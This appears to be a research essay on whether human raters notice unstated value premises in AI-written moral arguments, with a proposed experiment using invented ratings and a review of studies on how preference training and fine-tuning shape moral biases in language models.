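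Raters said separately whether they agreed with the answer and with the justification, but the researchers averaged the two. Accepting the answer and rejecting the justification therefore produced the same score, 0.5, as doing the reverse. A rater who noticed a leap to a conclusion they shared would accept the answer and reject the justification. Reporting the two questions separately would show how many raters did this, although some would have rejected the justification for other reasons.

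All these models are now several generations old, so the results may not apply to current ones, which could argue better or simply write more smoothly. The models' age matters less for whether people notice a missing premise, because that depends largely on the reader.

Researchers who test models' moral competence also tend to study conclusions more than reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested this competence. All but one assessed the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts.

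### Good style and bad arguments

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, attributes the high ratings to the model's writing style. The objection is plausible. Even after the researchers limited the length of GPT-4's passages, they averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' passages. When raters later learned that a computer had written half the passages, 70% named word choice as a difference between the two sources and 70% named length.

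Style probably doesn't explain all of the models' advantage over Appiah. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, and that this could account for part of its advantage but not all of it. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, and it still did slightly better than Appiah when raters didn't know the source. Matching his style may have removed most of the advantage, but GPT-4 is also an older model than GPT-4o, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference made the lead smaller.

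Garcia and colleagues suggest that style affects agreement indirectly. Length, typos and words like "I" affected whether raters thought a person had written the text, and raters agreed less with text they attributed to AI. These features had no direct link with agreement. This indirect effect can't explain the results of Aharoni and colleagues, because almost none of their raters suspected AI when they judged quality.

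Good writing can outweigh a leap from is to ought when only some raters notice the leap. Suppose good writing raises an argument's rating by 1 point, and a leap lowers it by 2 points among raters who notice. If a quarter of raters notice, the leap lowers the average rating by 0.5 points. Raters would then give a well-written argument with the leap a higher average rating than a clumsy argument without one, even though none of them approves of the leap.

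### How readers treat such leaps elsewhere

People accept moral conclusions that go beyond the facts they have read. In *Drawing Moral Inferences from Descriptive Science*, Friedrich, Kierniesky and Cardon (1989) gave students summaries of social science research, then asked them to judge statements that drew moral conclusions from the findings. Students often judged these statements true, and more often when the findings agreed with their own attitudes. Attitudes had even more influence in a second test seven weeks later.

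This study measures whether people endorse the leap better than it measures whether they notice it. A student who agrees that research on adverts for sugary food shows that advertisers need restraining may have missed the value premise or found it too obvious to mention. The influence of attitudes on students' answers fits both explanations, since people who hold a value can easily supply it as a premise.

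People have more chance to object in research on fallacies. In one large online study, 1,325 Finns rated the justification for 50 deliberately bad arguments on subjects such as euthanasia and genetically modified food. Some were appeals to nature, such as the argument that the world should not use more nuclear power because splitting atoms is unnatural. Participants were told to consider only the quality of the justification, but they still gave higher ratings to arguments for conclusions they liked. This was true whatever their thinking style or scientific literacy.

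An appeal to nature is an is-to-ought inference, so this is fairly direct evidence that people judge such inferences partly by their conclusions. But a low rating doesn't show which flaw a person saw. Someone might reject the nuclear argument because they noticed the missing premise, or because they think nuclear fission does occur in nature.

*Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy* (Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri, 2022) reviews research that suggests why people might miss a leap in an argument. People readily ask whether a premise is believable, but they often avoid the harder task of asking whether it supports the conclusion. In one experiment, participants judged plausibility even after explicit instructions to judge the connection between reason and claim.

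A reader who checks only the premise of an argument can easily miss a leap from is to ought. For example, "Most towns close their market street on Sundays" may be true, and a reader who confirms it may feel that they have checked the argument, even though the flaw is in the step to "so ours should too".

However, neither the 14 types of fallacy that Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri used nor the five in the larger Finnish study included appeals to tradition or popularity, the kinds of leap that longevity bias and commonness inferences would make attractive. Such appeals are also harder to score. Some argumentation theorists think appeals to popularity are legitimate in certain settings, while others consider them weak but reasonable contributions to a discussion. A rater who gives some credit to such an appeal, or to Burke's argument from survival, has not necessarily made a mistake.

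Experts can agree about simple cases. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri wrote 63 arguments meant to be fallacious and asked three specialists to rate them. They dropped any argument that a specialist found difficult to assess or that the specialists placed on opposite sides of the scale, which left 53 (84%). But these were short, textbook-style examples, such as the claim that cat owners are more easygoing than other people because petting cats relieves stress. Annotators reading a page of fluent moral advice would first have to find the leap, so they would probably agree less often.

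No published study appears to have inserted is-to-ought leaps into moral arguments written by AI and counted how many raters noticed them. The claim that raters miss these leaps is therefore an extrapolation from how people respond to fallacies and summaries of research. The extrapolation is reasonable, but it provides no estimate of how often raters miss the leaps.

### A proposed experiment

Researchers could find out whether raters notice the leap by varying whether an argument states its bridge premise and whether its conclusion supports the status quo. The study below is a proposal, and all its ratings are invented.

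Every rater would read an AI-written argument that a town should close its market street to cars on Sundays because most similar towns do. Half the raters would see a version that adds the bridge premise "what most towns do is the right thing to do", and the other half would see one with an equally long sentence of harmless detail about those towns, so that length could not affect the ratings. Half of each group would learn that the town already closes the street, and the rest that the street is open to cars. The same argument would then support the status quo for some raters and oppose it for others. This requires an argument from commonness rather than tradition, because "we have always done this" can only support what is already in place.

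The bridge premise must be doubtful. If it were "towns should prevent accidents", nearly everyone would accept it, and stating it would change nothing.

Raters who notice the leap will supply the doubtful premise themselves, so they should rate the argument about the same whether it states the premise or omits it. But if they also dislike the omission, they should rate the incomplete version lower. Raters who miss the leap should prefer the incomplete version, because they never see the claim they would have rejected.

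Setting aside any such dislike, let p be the share of raters who miss the leap, S the average rating from people who miss it, and T the average rating from people who are aware of the premise, whether they read it or supplied it. Then:

average when the premise is omitted = p × S + (1 − p) × T

average when the premise is stated = T

gain from omitting it = p × (S − T)

Average ratings can show that some raters miss the leap, but not how many. For example, raters might give an argument 7 if they miss the leap, and 4 if they notice it or if the missing premise is stated. If 60% miss the leap, the argument averages 5.8 without the premise and 4.0 with it, so omitting the premise gains 1.8 points. The gain would also be 1.8 if 90% missed the leap but gave the argument only 6.

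To find out how many raters notice the leap, researchers would need to follow the rating with a question such as "Does the conclusion depend on a value claim that the text doesn't state? If so, what is it?" The right answer is yes for the incomplete version and no for the complete one. Researchers should ask about both versions because some people will always suspect that something is missing. If 70% say yes to the incomplete version but 60% also say yes to the complete one, few raters have detected the leap.

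Finally, raters should say whether they accept the premise that what most towns do is right. Raters who praised the incomplete argument failed to notice the leap if they reject this premise. If they accept it, they only let the writer leave out something they already believed.

The results might look like this, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| The argument's conclusion | Premise omitted | Premise stated | Gain from omitting it |
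|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the street closed (for the status quo) | 6.2 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Start closing the street (against the status quo) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

People demand more justification for changing a rule than for keeping it, so we should expect higher ratings in the first row whether or not anyone misses the leap. The last column is more informative. If people are less watchful when an argument defends the status quo, omitting the premise should raise ratings more in the first row than in the second, as it does in this example. If the increases are equal, status quo bias is raising the ratings without making the leap harder to notice. Unequal increases could also mean that people who miss the leap give higher ratings to arguments for the status quo, so researchers would need the question about missing claims to confirm that more people missed the leap in the first row.

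The pattern might reverse among people who welcome change, since they rated long-standing things lower in the 2016 experiments on longevity bias. Researchers should therefore measure participants' resistance to change before they read any arguments, and use arguments on several topics so that the result doesn't depend on opinions about traffic.

If each person rates one argument, the experiment would need about 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two gains. That is four times as many as it would need to detect a difference of the same size between two groups.

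Researchers should also run a version in which raters compare the complete and incomplete arguments side by side, as people who supply training data often do. The extra sentence would then be easy to spot, and raters might notice a leap they would have missed in a single text. They might also choose the incomplete argument because it contains nothing objectionable.

### What might help raters

Meincke and colleagues point out that ordinary raters may miss subtle flaws in a model's reasoning, which suggests using experts. In their pilot study, 11 members of a small panel of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's without knowing the source. They found GPT-4's more useful 55.5% of the time, but with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. The experts were judging usefulness, so their choices don't show whether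 they would catch a missing premise.

Specific skills may matter more than a job title. In the large Finnish study, scientific reasoning and a willingness to revise one's views were the best predictors of recognising fallacies. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri also cite evidence that familiarity with fallacies helps people recognise them in real examples. A short course on is-to-ought leaps might therefore help raters more than a degree in ethics, though this is a guess.

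The effect of such a course might not last. In one experiment, 116 people read essays about psychological research, some of which included a brief warning against drawing moral conclusions from the findings. The warnings worked at first, but within two weeks the people who had read them were drawing such conclusions as often as those who hadn't. Putting the warning at the beginning or the end made no difference. A company could address this by showing raters a reminder with every text, though they might learn to ignore it.

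When Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri told 58 volunteers to judge arguments analytically, the volunteers took longer but did not change their minds more often. Mouse tracking showed that when people answered wrongly, the cursor had often veered towards the right answer on the way. Some people may sense that an argument is weak without acting on it, and a more specific question than an instruction to think analytically might reveal this.

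The most promising question to ask raters is what premise the argument is missing. Before giving a score, they could complete the sentence "This conclusion follows only if…" and then say whether they accept what they wrote. Two findings support this. People judged arguments better when they rated the believability of the premises and the strength of the argument separately. And when Lewry and colleagues asked directly about moral progress, participants could recognise that a speaker believed in it even though the speaker hadn't said so. But writing down a premise is harder than recognising one, and nobody seems to have tried this with moral arguments written by AI.

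The second half of the question matters because most unstated premises are harmless. Without it, raters might mark down "use olive oil, it will taste better" for not stating that better taste is desirable. Researchers could test the prompt in the proposed experiment by giving it to half the raters. If it works, omitting a doubtful premise should raise ratings less than it does without the prompt, while ratings of the complete argument stay the same. If ratings of both versions fall equally, the prompt has only made raters harsher.

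The same check applies to telling raters that a text comes from AI. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, this disclosure reduced the share of choices favouring GPT-4's advice from 53.7% to 46.8%. But distrust of AI could lower the ratings of good and bad arguments alike. Disclosure would help with leaps only if it lowered the ratings of arguments that contain them more than the ratings of other arguments.

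Extrinsic explanations might also help raters. A note beside the argument about the market street could state that most towns closed theirs because a national grant once paid them to. The experiment in which such explanations slightly lowered approval of common habits suggests that raters might then be less impressed by what most towns do. That would be reasonable, since towns that acted for the money provide little evidence that the closures work. However, a rater could think less of the closures and still not see that the argument lacks a premise. The note could also mislead raters, because a grant may have paid for something worth having.

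## Whether models trained on human judgments make the same leap

Preference training adjusts a model to produce the kinds of answers raters preferred, whatever their reasons. If raters tend to choose moral arguments that omit a doubtful bridge premise, the model should learn to omit it too. No published study appears to have traced this omission from raters' choices to a model's answers. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the mathematics of preference training and tests of related tendencies in language models.

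### From raters' choices to rewards

Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. The company uses many such choices to build a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score, or reward. It then adjusts the language model to write answers with higher rewards. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from pairwise comparisons:

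P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and as A's lead grows, it approaches 100% without reaching it. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in reward that matches an observed split:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(share who choose A / share who choose B)

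Suppose answers A and B both argue that a town should close its market street on Sundays because most towns do. They are identical except that B states the bridge premise, "what most towns do is the right thing to do". If raters split evenly, the difference in reward is ln(50/50) = 0, so training favours neither answer. If 60% choose A, A's reward is higher by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41, so training favours leaving the premise out.

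The effect of that 0.41 depends on how far training can move the model. Companies usually penalise departures from the model's earlier behaviour, so that the pursuit of rewards doesn't ruin its writing. If β is the weight of this penalty, the ideal result of training is:

new odds of omitting the premise = old odds × e^(reward difference / β)

The table applies this to a model that omitted the premise in 80% of such arguments (odds of 4 to 1) before preference training.

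| Raters who choose the answer without the premise | Difference in reward | Omissions after training, heavy penalty (β = 1) | Omissions after training, light penalty (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 73% | 35% |
| 50% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 83% | 92% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 86% | 97% |

If raters are indifferent, the model keeps its habit of omitting the premise, and the habit weakens only if they prefer the complete argument. With a light penalty, a modest majority of raters can make the model's behaviour nearly uniform. Here the model ends up omitting the premise 97% of the time, although 40% of raters wanted it stated. Real training never reaches the ideal result exactly, so these figures only illustrate the direction and rough size of the effect.

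The same 60-40 split can arise for different reasons. Suppose a fifth of the raters always chose the answer without the premise and the rest chose at random. That fifth may have missed the leap, liked the shorter answer, or read the premise in the longer one and disagreed with it. The reward is the same in every case, so even raters who notice a doubtful premise can teach a model to omit it.

In actual training data, two answers usually differ in length and tone, and often in their conclusions, and few of them are moral arguments. A reward model may never learn a preference as specific as omitting doubtful value claims. It could instead learn that raters like short answers, or answers with nothing to object to. Either preference would lead the language model to omit bridge premises in general, including harmless ones such as "a tastier dinner is better."

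Omitting a premise is also different from relying on a bad one. Both answers about the market street rely on what most towns do. Raters who always chose the complete version would teach the model to state its premise, which makes the argument easier to reject, but they wouldn't teach it to find a better argument. They would need another answer to choose for that, such as one based on the accidents a closure would prevent.

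### Habits that raters did not create

During pretraining, before any rater sees its answers, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. People who write "everyone does it" rarely add the premise that would complete the argument, so a model could pick up the leap at this stage. The word "normal" might also contribute, since Bear and Knobe found that people use it for a mixture of the average and the ideal. If raters were then indifferent to the leap, the model would keep making it after preference training, as in the table's second row.

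Some companies also have another model compare the answers, often using a written list of principles. They seldom publish how much of their feedback comes from people, so it is hard to say how much raters' weaknesses matter for current models.

A judge model can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Raters who slightly prefer the answer without the premise might split 55-45. A single model with the same preference, if it gives the same verdict every time, would choose that answer in all 100 comparisons. No finite difference between the two answers' rewards matches a 100-0 split, so training would keep widening the difference until something else stopped it.

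However, judge models can be erratic. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models compare pairs of items and found that the order decided the choice in 30% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. If a company shuffles the order, this order effect weakens a judge's influence without pushing it in any direction. Suppose order alone decides half of a judge's verdicts, and the other half favour omitting the premise by 60 to 40. The overall split is then 55 to 45, and the difference in reward falls from 0.41 to 0.20.

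### What fine-tuning did to moral advice

The best evidence that later training can introduce a moral bias is Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They studied whether language models share people's omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm caused by failing to act. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, they tested OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, all now more than two years old.

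*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, a 2024 preprint, describes four studies. In the first, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of a group. When dilemmas set costs and benefits against moral rules, such as a rule against killing, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and they favored inaction more strongly than people did.

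The second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias and also found that most models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. For example, if someone hates their job but the job helps many people, a model might answer "no" to both "Should I quit?" and "Should I stay?", which amounts to advising them to stay in one case and to leave in the other. People did not show this second bias. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The models again showed both biases and people showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Cheung and colleagues preregistered the second and third studies.

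When the choice was between helping others and helping oneself, people took the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also took it about half the time when it required action, but 404 Media reports that they took it 99.25% of the time, on average, when it meant doing nothing. A leaning towards both altruism and inaction would explain this pattern, since the two would cancel out when altruism required action and reinforce each other when it didn't. The models may therefore have matched people only by coincidence when altruism required action. Rewording a question so that "yes" became "no" moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

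In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, PsyPost reports. The version that had only been pretrained did not, and neither did Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases probably arise when companies fine-tune models into chatbots.

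A model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned to answer questions reliably, so its answers may be too random to reveal a bias. The comparison with Centaur is more informative because Centaur has also been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning in itself therefore doesn't seem to produce the biases, and something about the chatbot version must be responsible. But that version's training would normally include example answers and safety rules as well as raters' preferences, and the study can't show which of these mattered. It also covers only one family of models.

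Researchers studying other cognitive biases exchanged fine-tuning data between models with different patterns of bias and found that the biases depended mainly on pretraining. The explanation may differ from bias to bias, so neither result shows where a tendency to skip bridge premises would come from.

### A bias that people do not share

The models' tendency to answer "no" can't simply be copied from humans, because the people in the studies hardly showed it. Raters may differ from those people, and they also judge what a chatbot should say rather than choosing for themselves. A person who would quit the job might still prefer a chatbot that advises against drastic steps. If many raters reward caution, and cautious answers often begin with "no", a model could learn to answer "no" even where "no" isn't the cautious answer.

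This would also explain why Centaur lacked the bias, since its training data recorded what people chose for themselves. The explanation is only a guess, because nobody has examined the preferences used to train the chatbot version of Llama. But if it is right, we can't predict whether a model will learn to omit a premise just from how well people notice when one is missing in their own reasoning. Raters who would never accept "most towns do it, so we should" from a councillor might still reward a chatbot for a brief, confident answer with the same reasoning.

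Cheung and colleagues' results are indirect evidence in another way. A model that advises against diverting a runaway trolley has not inferred that anything is right because it is old, common or already in place. Omission bias can even work against what is in place, as with the street closure that lapses unless the council renews it. In these studies, fine-tuning probably changed moral advice in ways nobody intended, which makes it more plausible that fine-tuning could teach a model an is-to-ought leap. The studies didn't test for one.

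A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of moral arguments. One copy would learn from the choices of ordinary raters, and the other from the choices of raters who first had to complete the sentence "This conclusion follows only if…". Researchers would then ask both copies and the original model for arguments on new topics and count how many of the arguments omit a doubtful premise. If the first copy omitted such premises more often than the original model and the second copy did not, raters' inattention would be the likely cause.

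### Omission bias in newer models

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 218 pairs of dilemmas, up from the 13 that Cheung and colleagues had used. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them.

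A model that consistently favours a quick death for the deer will answer yes to the first version and no to the second. A model that answers no to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and they count answering yes to both as action bias. The deer is alive at the start of both versions, so a model that prefers to keep things as they are would answer no to the first and yes to the second. The test therefore separates omission bias from at least one form of status quo bias.

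The table gives results for nine of the 13 models, where "B" stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
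| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

If models answered at random, with yes and no equally likely, they would give about as many double yeses as double noes. The eight models in the main test averaged 6% double yeses and 30% double noes, so they leaned towards either inaction or the word "no". The results don't distinguish between these, because "no" meant inaction in every question. The habit that Cheung and colleagues found, of saying "no" however the question is worded, would also raise the share of double noes. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in some versions would separate the two explanations, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

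Cheung and colleagues reported strong biases in several models, including GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o answered no to both questions in only 6% of these pairs. A model's apparent bias evidently depends a great deal on the dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had also picked difficult ones, on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to follow different ethical theories. In a sample of the dilemmas they left out, the eight models answered no to both questions about 12% of the time on average. No people took part, so we can't tell from the results whether models are more biased than people.

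Results from Lee and colleagues bear on the idea of asking raters to name a missing premise. When models had to state a general moral principle before answering, double noes fell from 30% to 21% on average, and consistent pairs rose from 64% to 68%. Telling models to think step by step worked better, with 14% double noes and 72% consistent pairs. But when models had to answer first and then argue for the opposite, double noes rose to 40%, perhaps because a model that has already answered tends to defend its answer. Stating a principle first also raised the smaller Llama model's double noes from 49% to 90%. If raters vary as much as models do, a prompt that helps on average could still make some raters' answers worse.

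Status quo bias is closer than omission bias to an is-to-ought inference, and researchers have tested models for it too. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) used 30,000 tests to check 20 models for 30 biases. Huang and colleagues reused that study's material on status quo bias and three other biases, such as sticking with a plan because of money already spent. Wording designed to trigger a bias moved the three models' answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on average, on a 100-point scale. These averages combine all four biases, so they don't show how strong status quo bias was.

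Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases with prompts. Telling models to judge options on their merits, regardless of order, greatly reduced the tendency to choose the first one. A similar warning about shortcuts in judgment slightly increased the biases it was meant to reduce. Simply warning a model about status quo bias may therefore not help.

### Whether models can find the missing premise

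A model that omits a bridge premise may still be able to identify it when asked. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can reason correctly about what people must or may do. In a typical problem, all first-year students must submit assignments, but Mia doesn't have to. The model must decide whether it follows that Mia is not a first-year student (it does). The five models, all from 2024, handled many such problems well but had trouble with negation.

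Every problem of this kind includes a rule about what people must do, so none tests whether models detect a missing rule. Researchers could easily adapt the problems by deleting the rule and asking whether "Mia is a first-year student" entails "Mia must submit assignments". They would also need versions where the deleted rule is unreasonable, because a model that accepts the shortened argument may only be filling in a rule that everyone knows.

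Ozeki and colleagues found that common sense can interfere with logic. On problems with a single premise, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the content agreed with common sense, but only 72% of the time when it didn't. This resembles the human tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion, although one of the five models, Phi-4, did better when the content contradicted common sense. Some of the "errors" are debatable. GPT-4o did not infer from the premise that people must look after their health that they "can choose to" do so. The researchers counted this as a mistake because whatever is obligatory is permitted, but "can choose to" suggests that one may also choose not to.

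Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic about models' abilities. They reanalysed a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered only about 70% of these points when they analysed 100 of the dilemmas freely. When asked to write such lists themselves, the models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

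The models' lists also included some standards that the philosophers' lists left out. Across 11 models, 371 of the points found only in the models' lists were about distinguishing fact from assumption, compared with 55 of the points found only in the philosophers' lists. For connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, the figures were 816 and 102. Both standards come close to requiring a bridge premise. But a value claim is only one kind of assumption, and a model can list a standard without meeting it. The gap between the lists and the free analyses suggests that models often omit standards they can name when asked.

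Listing points may also be easy. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters captured 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its own analyses covered only 54%. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't test for logical fallacies, so it doesn't show whether any of these models would detect an inference from "most towns do it" to "we should".

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) had copies of OpenAI's o4-mini debate whether free will exists. Each debater argued from an assigned philosophical outlook, and another copy judged every exchange. One debater argued that our experience of free will justifies holding people morally and legally responsible, partly on the grounds that most legal systems presuppose free will. An opponent objected that this argument derived an "ought" from purely descriptive premises.

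The accused debater pointed out that it had stated a bridge premise, roughly that practices are justified if they fit an essential feature of lived experience. The judge still upheld the accusation, by 0.70 to 0.30, because the debater had not defended this premise, which the judge even described as hidden. In Hume's terms, the judge was wrong to find a gap between fact and value, since the argument did contain a premise linking them, even though the judge had good reason to doubt it.

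Giovannelli and Kent report that the judge upheld this kind of accusation in nearly every case, whichever debater faced it. They suggest that the judge acts as an impartial check on moral claims that lack a justified bridge premise. The exchange about responsibility suggests instead that the judge accepts the accusation whether or not the premise is there. It also upheld 68% of all challenges in these debates, so it tended to side with the accuser anyway. To find out whether the judge can detect a missing premise, Giovannelli and Kent would need to compare its verdicts on otherwise identical arguments with and without one. The debaters also had instructions to attack each other's arguments, so the result doesn't show that a model would raise the objection unprompted.

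### Option order and wording

The results of all these tests depend on how researchers present the choices. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgments could change when the researchers merely relabeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, models answering opinion questions chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. If a questionnaire always listed "keep the current law" first, this tendency would look like status quo bias.

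The objection is serious for any test that uses a single wording, but researchers can address much of it by varying the wording and the order of the options. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) asked each of 22 models about each dilemma in three wordings and two orders, ten times each, and averaged the 60 answers. It then changed one morally relevant detail, for example by making the person in danger a member of the decision-maker's family. Most changes made models about 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. Since the averaging applied to both versions, a fixed preference for the first option can't explain the shift.

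Sauter and Schirmer also asked 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to family ties, whereas most models responded most to explicit statements of the benefits of breaking the rule. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did when the details changed. The comparison for any single model is rough because it uses only 20 dilemmas. Still, whether a model agrees with most people about an old custom does not by itself show whether it shares their longevity bias.

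To test a model for longevity bias, researchers should therefore measure how much a practice's stated age changes the model's rating of it. They could describe the same street closure as five or fifty years old, vary the wording and order as Sauter and Schirmer did, and compare the change in the model's ratings with the change in people's. Running the same test before and after preference training would show whether training had strengthened the bias.

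### Whether removing a bias would help

*CogBias* also reports that adjusting a model's internal activity as it answers can reduce biased responses by 26% to 32%. But in one model, the adjustment for biases in judgment lowered performance on other tasks by up to 19 percentage points. Even without such side effects, it isn't obvious that companies should remove every bias they can.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often serve them well, so a model without them may make worse decisions. Anyone removing biases from a model must also choose which to keep, and that choice is an ethical one. One criterion would be to keep the biases that work well in practice, but for moral advice someone has to decide what counts as working well. The step from "this habit usually helps people" to "the model should keep it" also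 needs a bridge premise.

Burke's argument from survival gives the objection some force in the case of longevity bias, since a model that gives age no weight may ignore evidence. It would be better for the model to give age the right weight. Researchers could test this the same way as with people. They could compare the model's verdict on a fifty-year-old street closure with its own estimates of how long good and harmful closures last, then check whether it becomes less confident when told that a landowner who profited from the closure had controlled the council.
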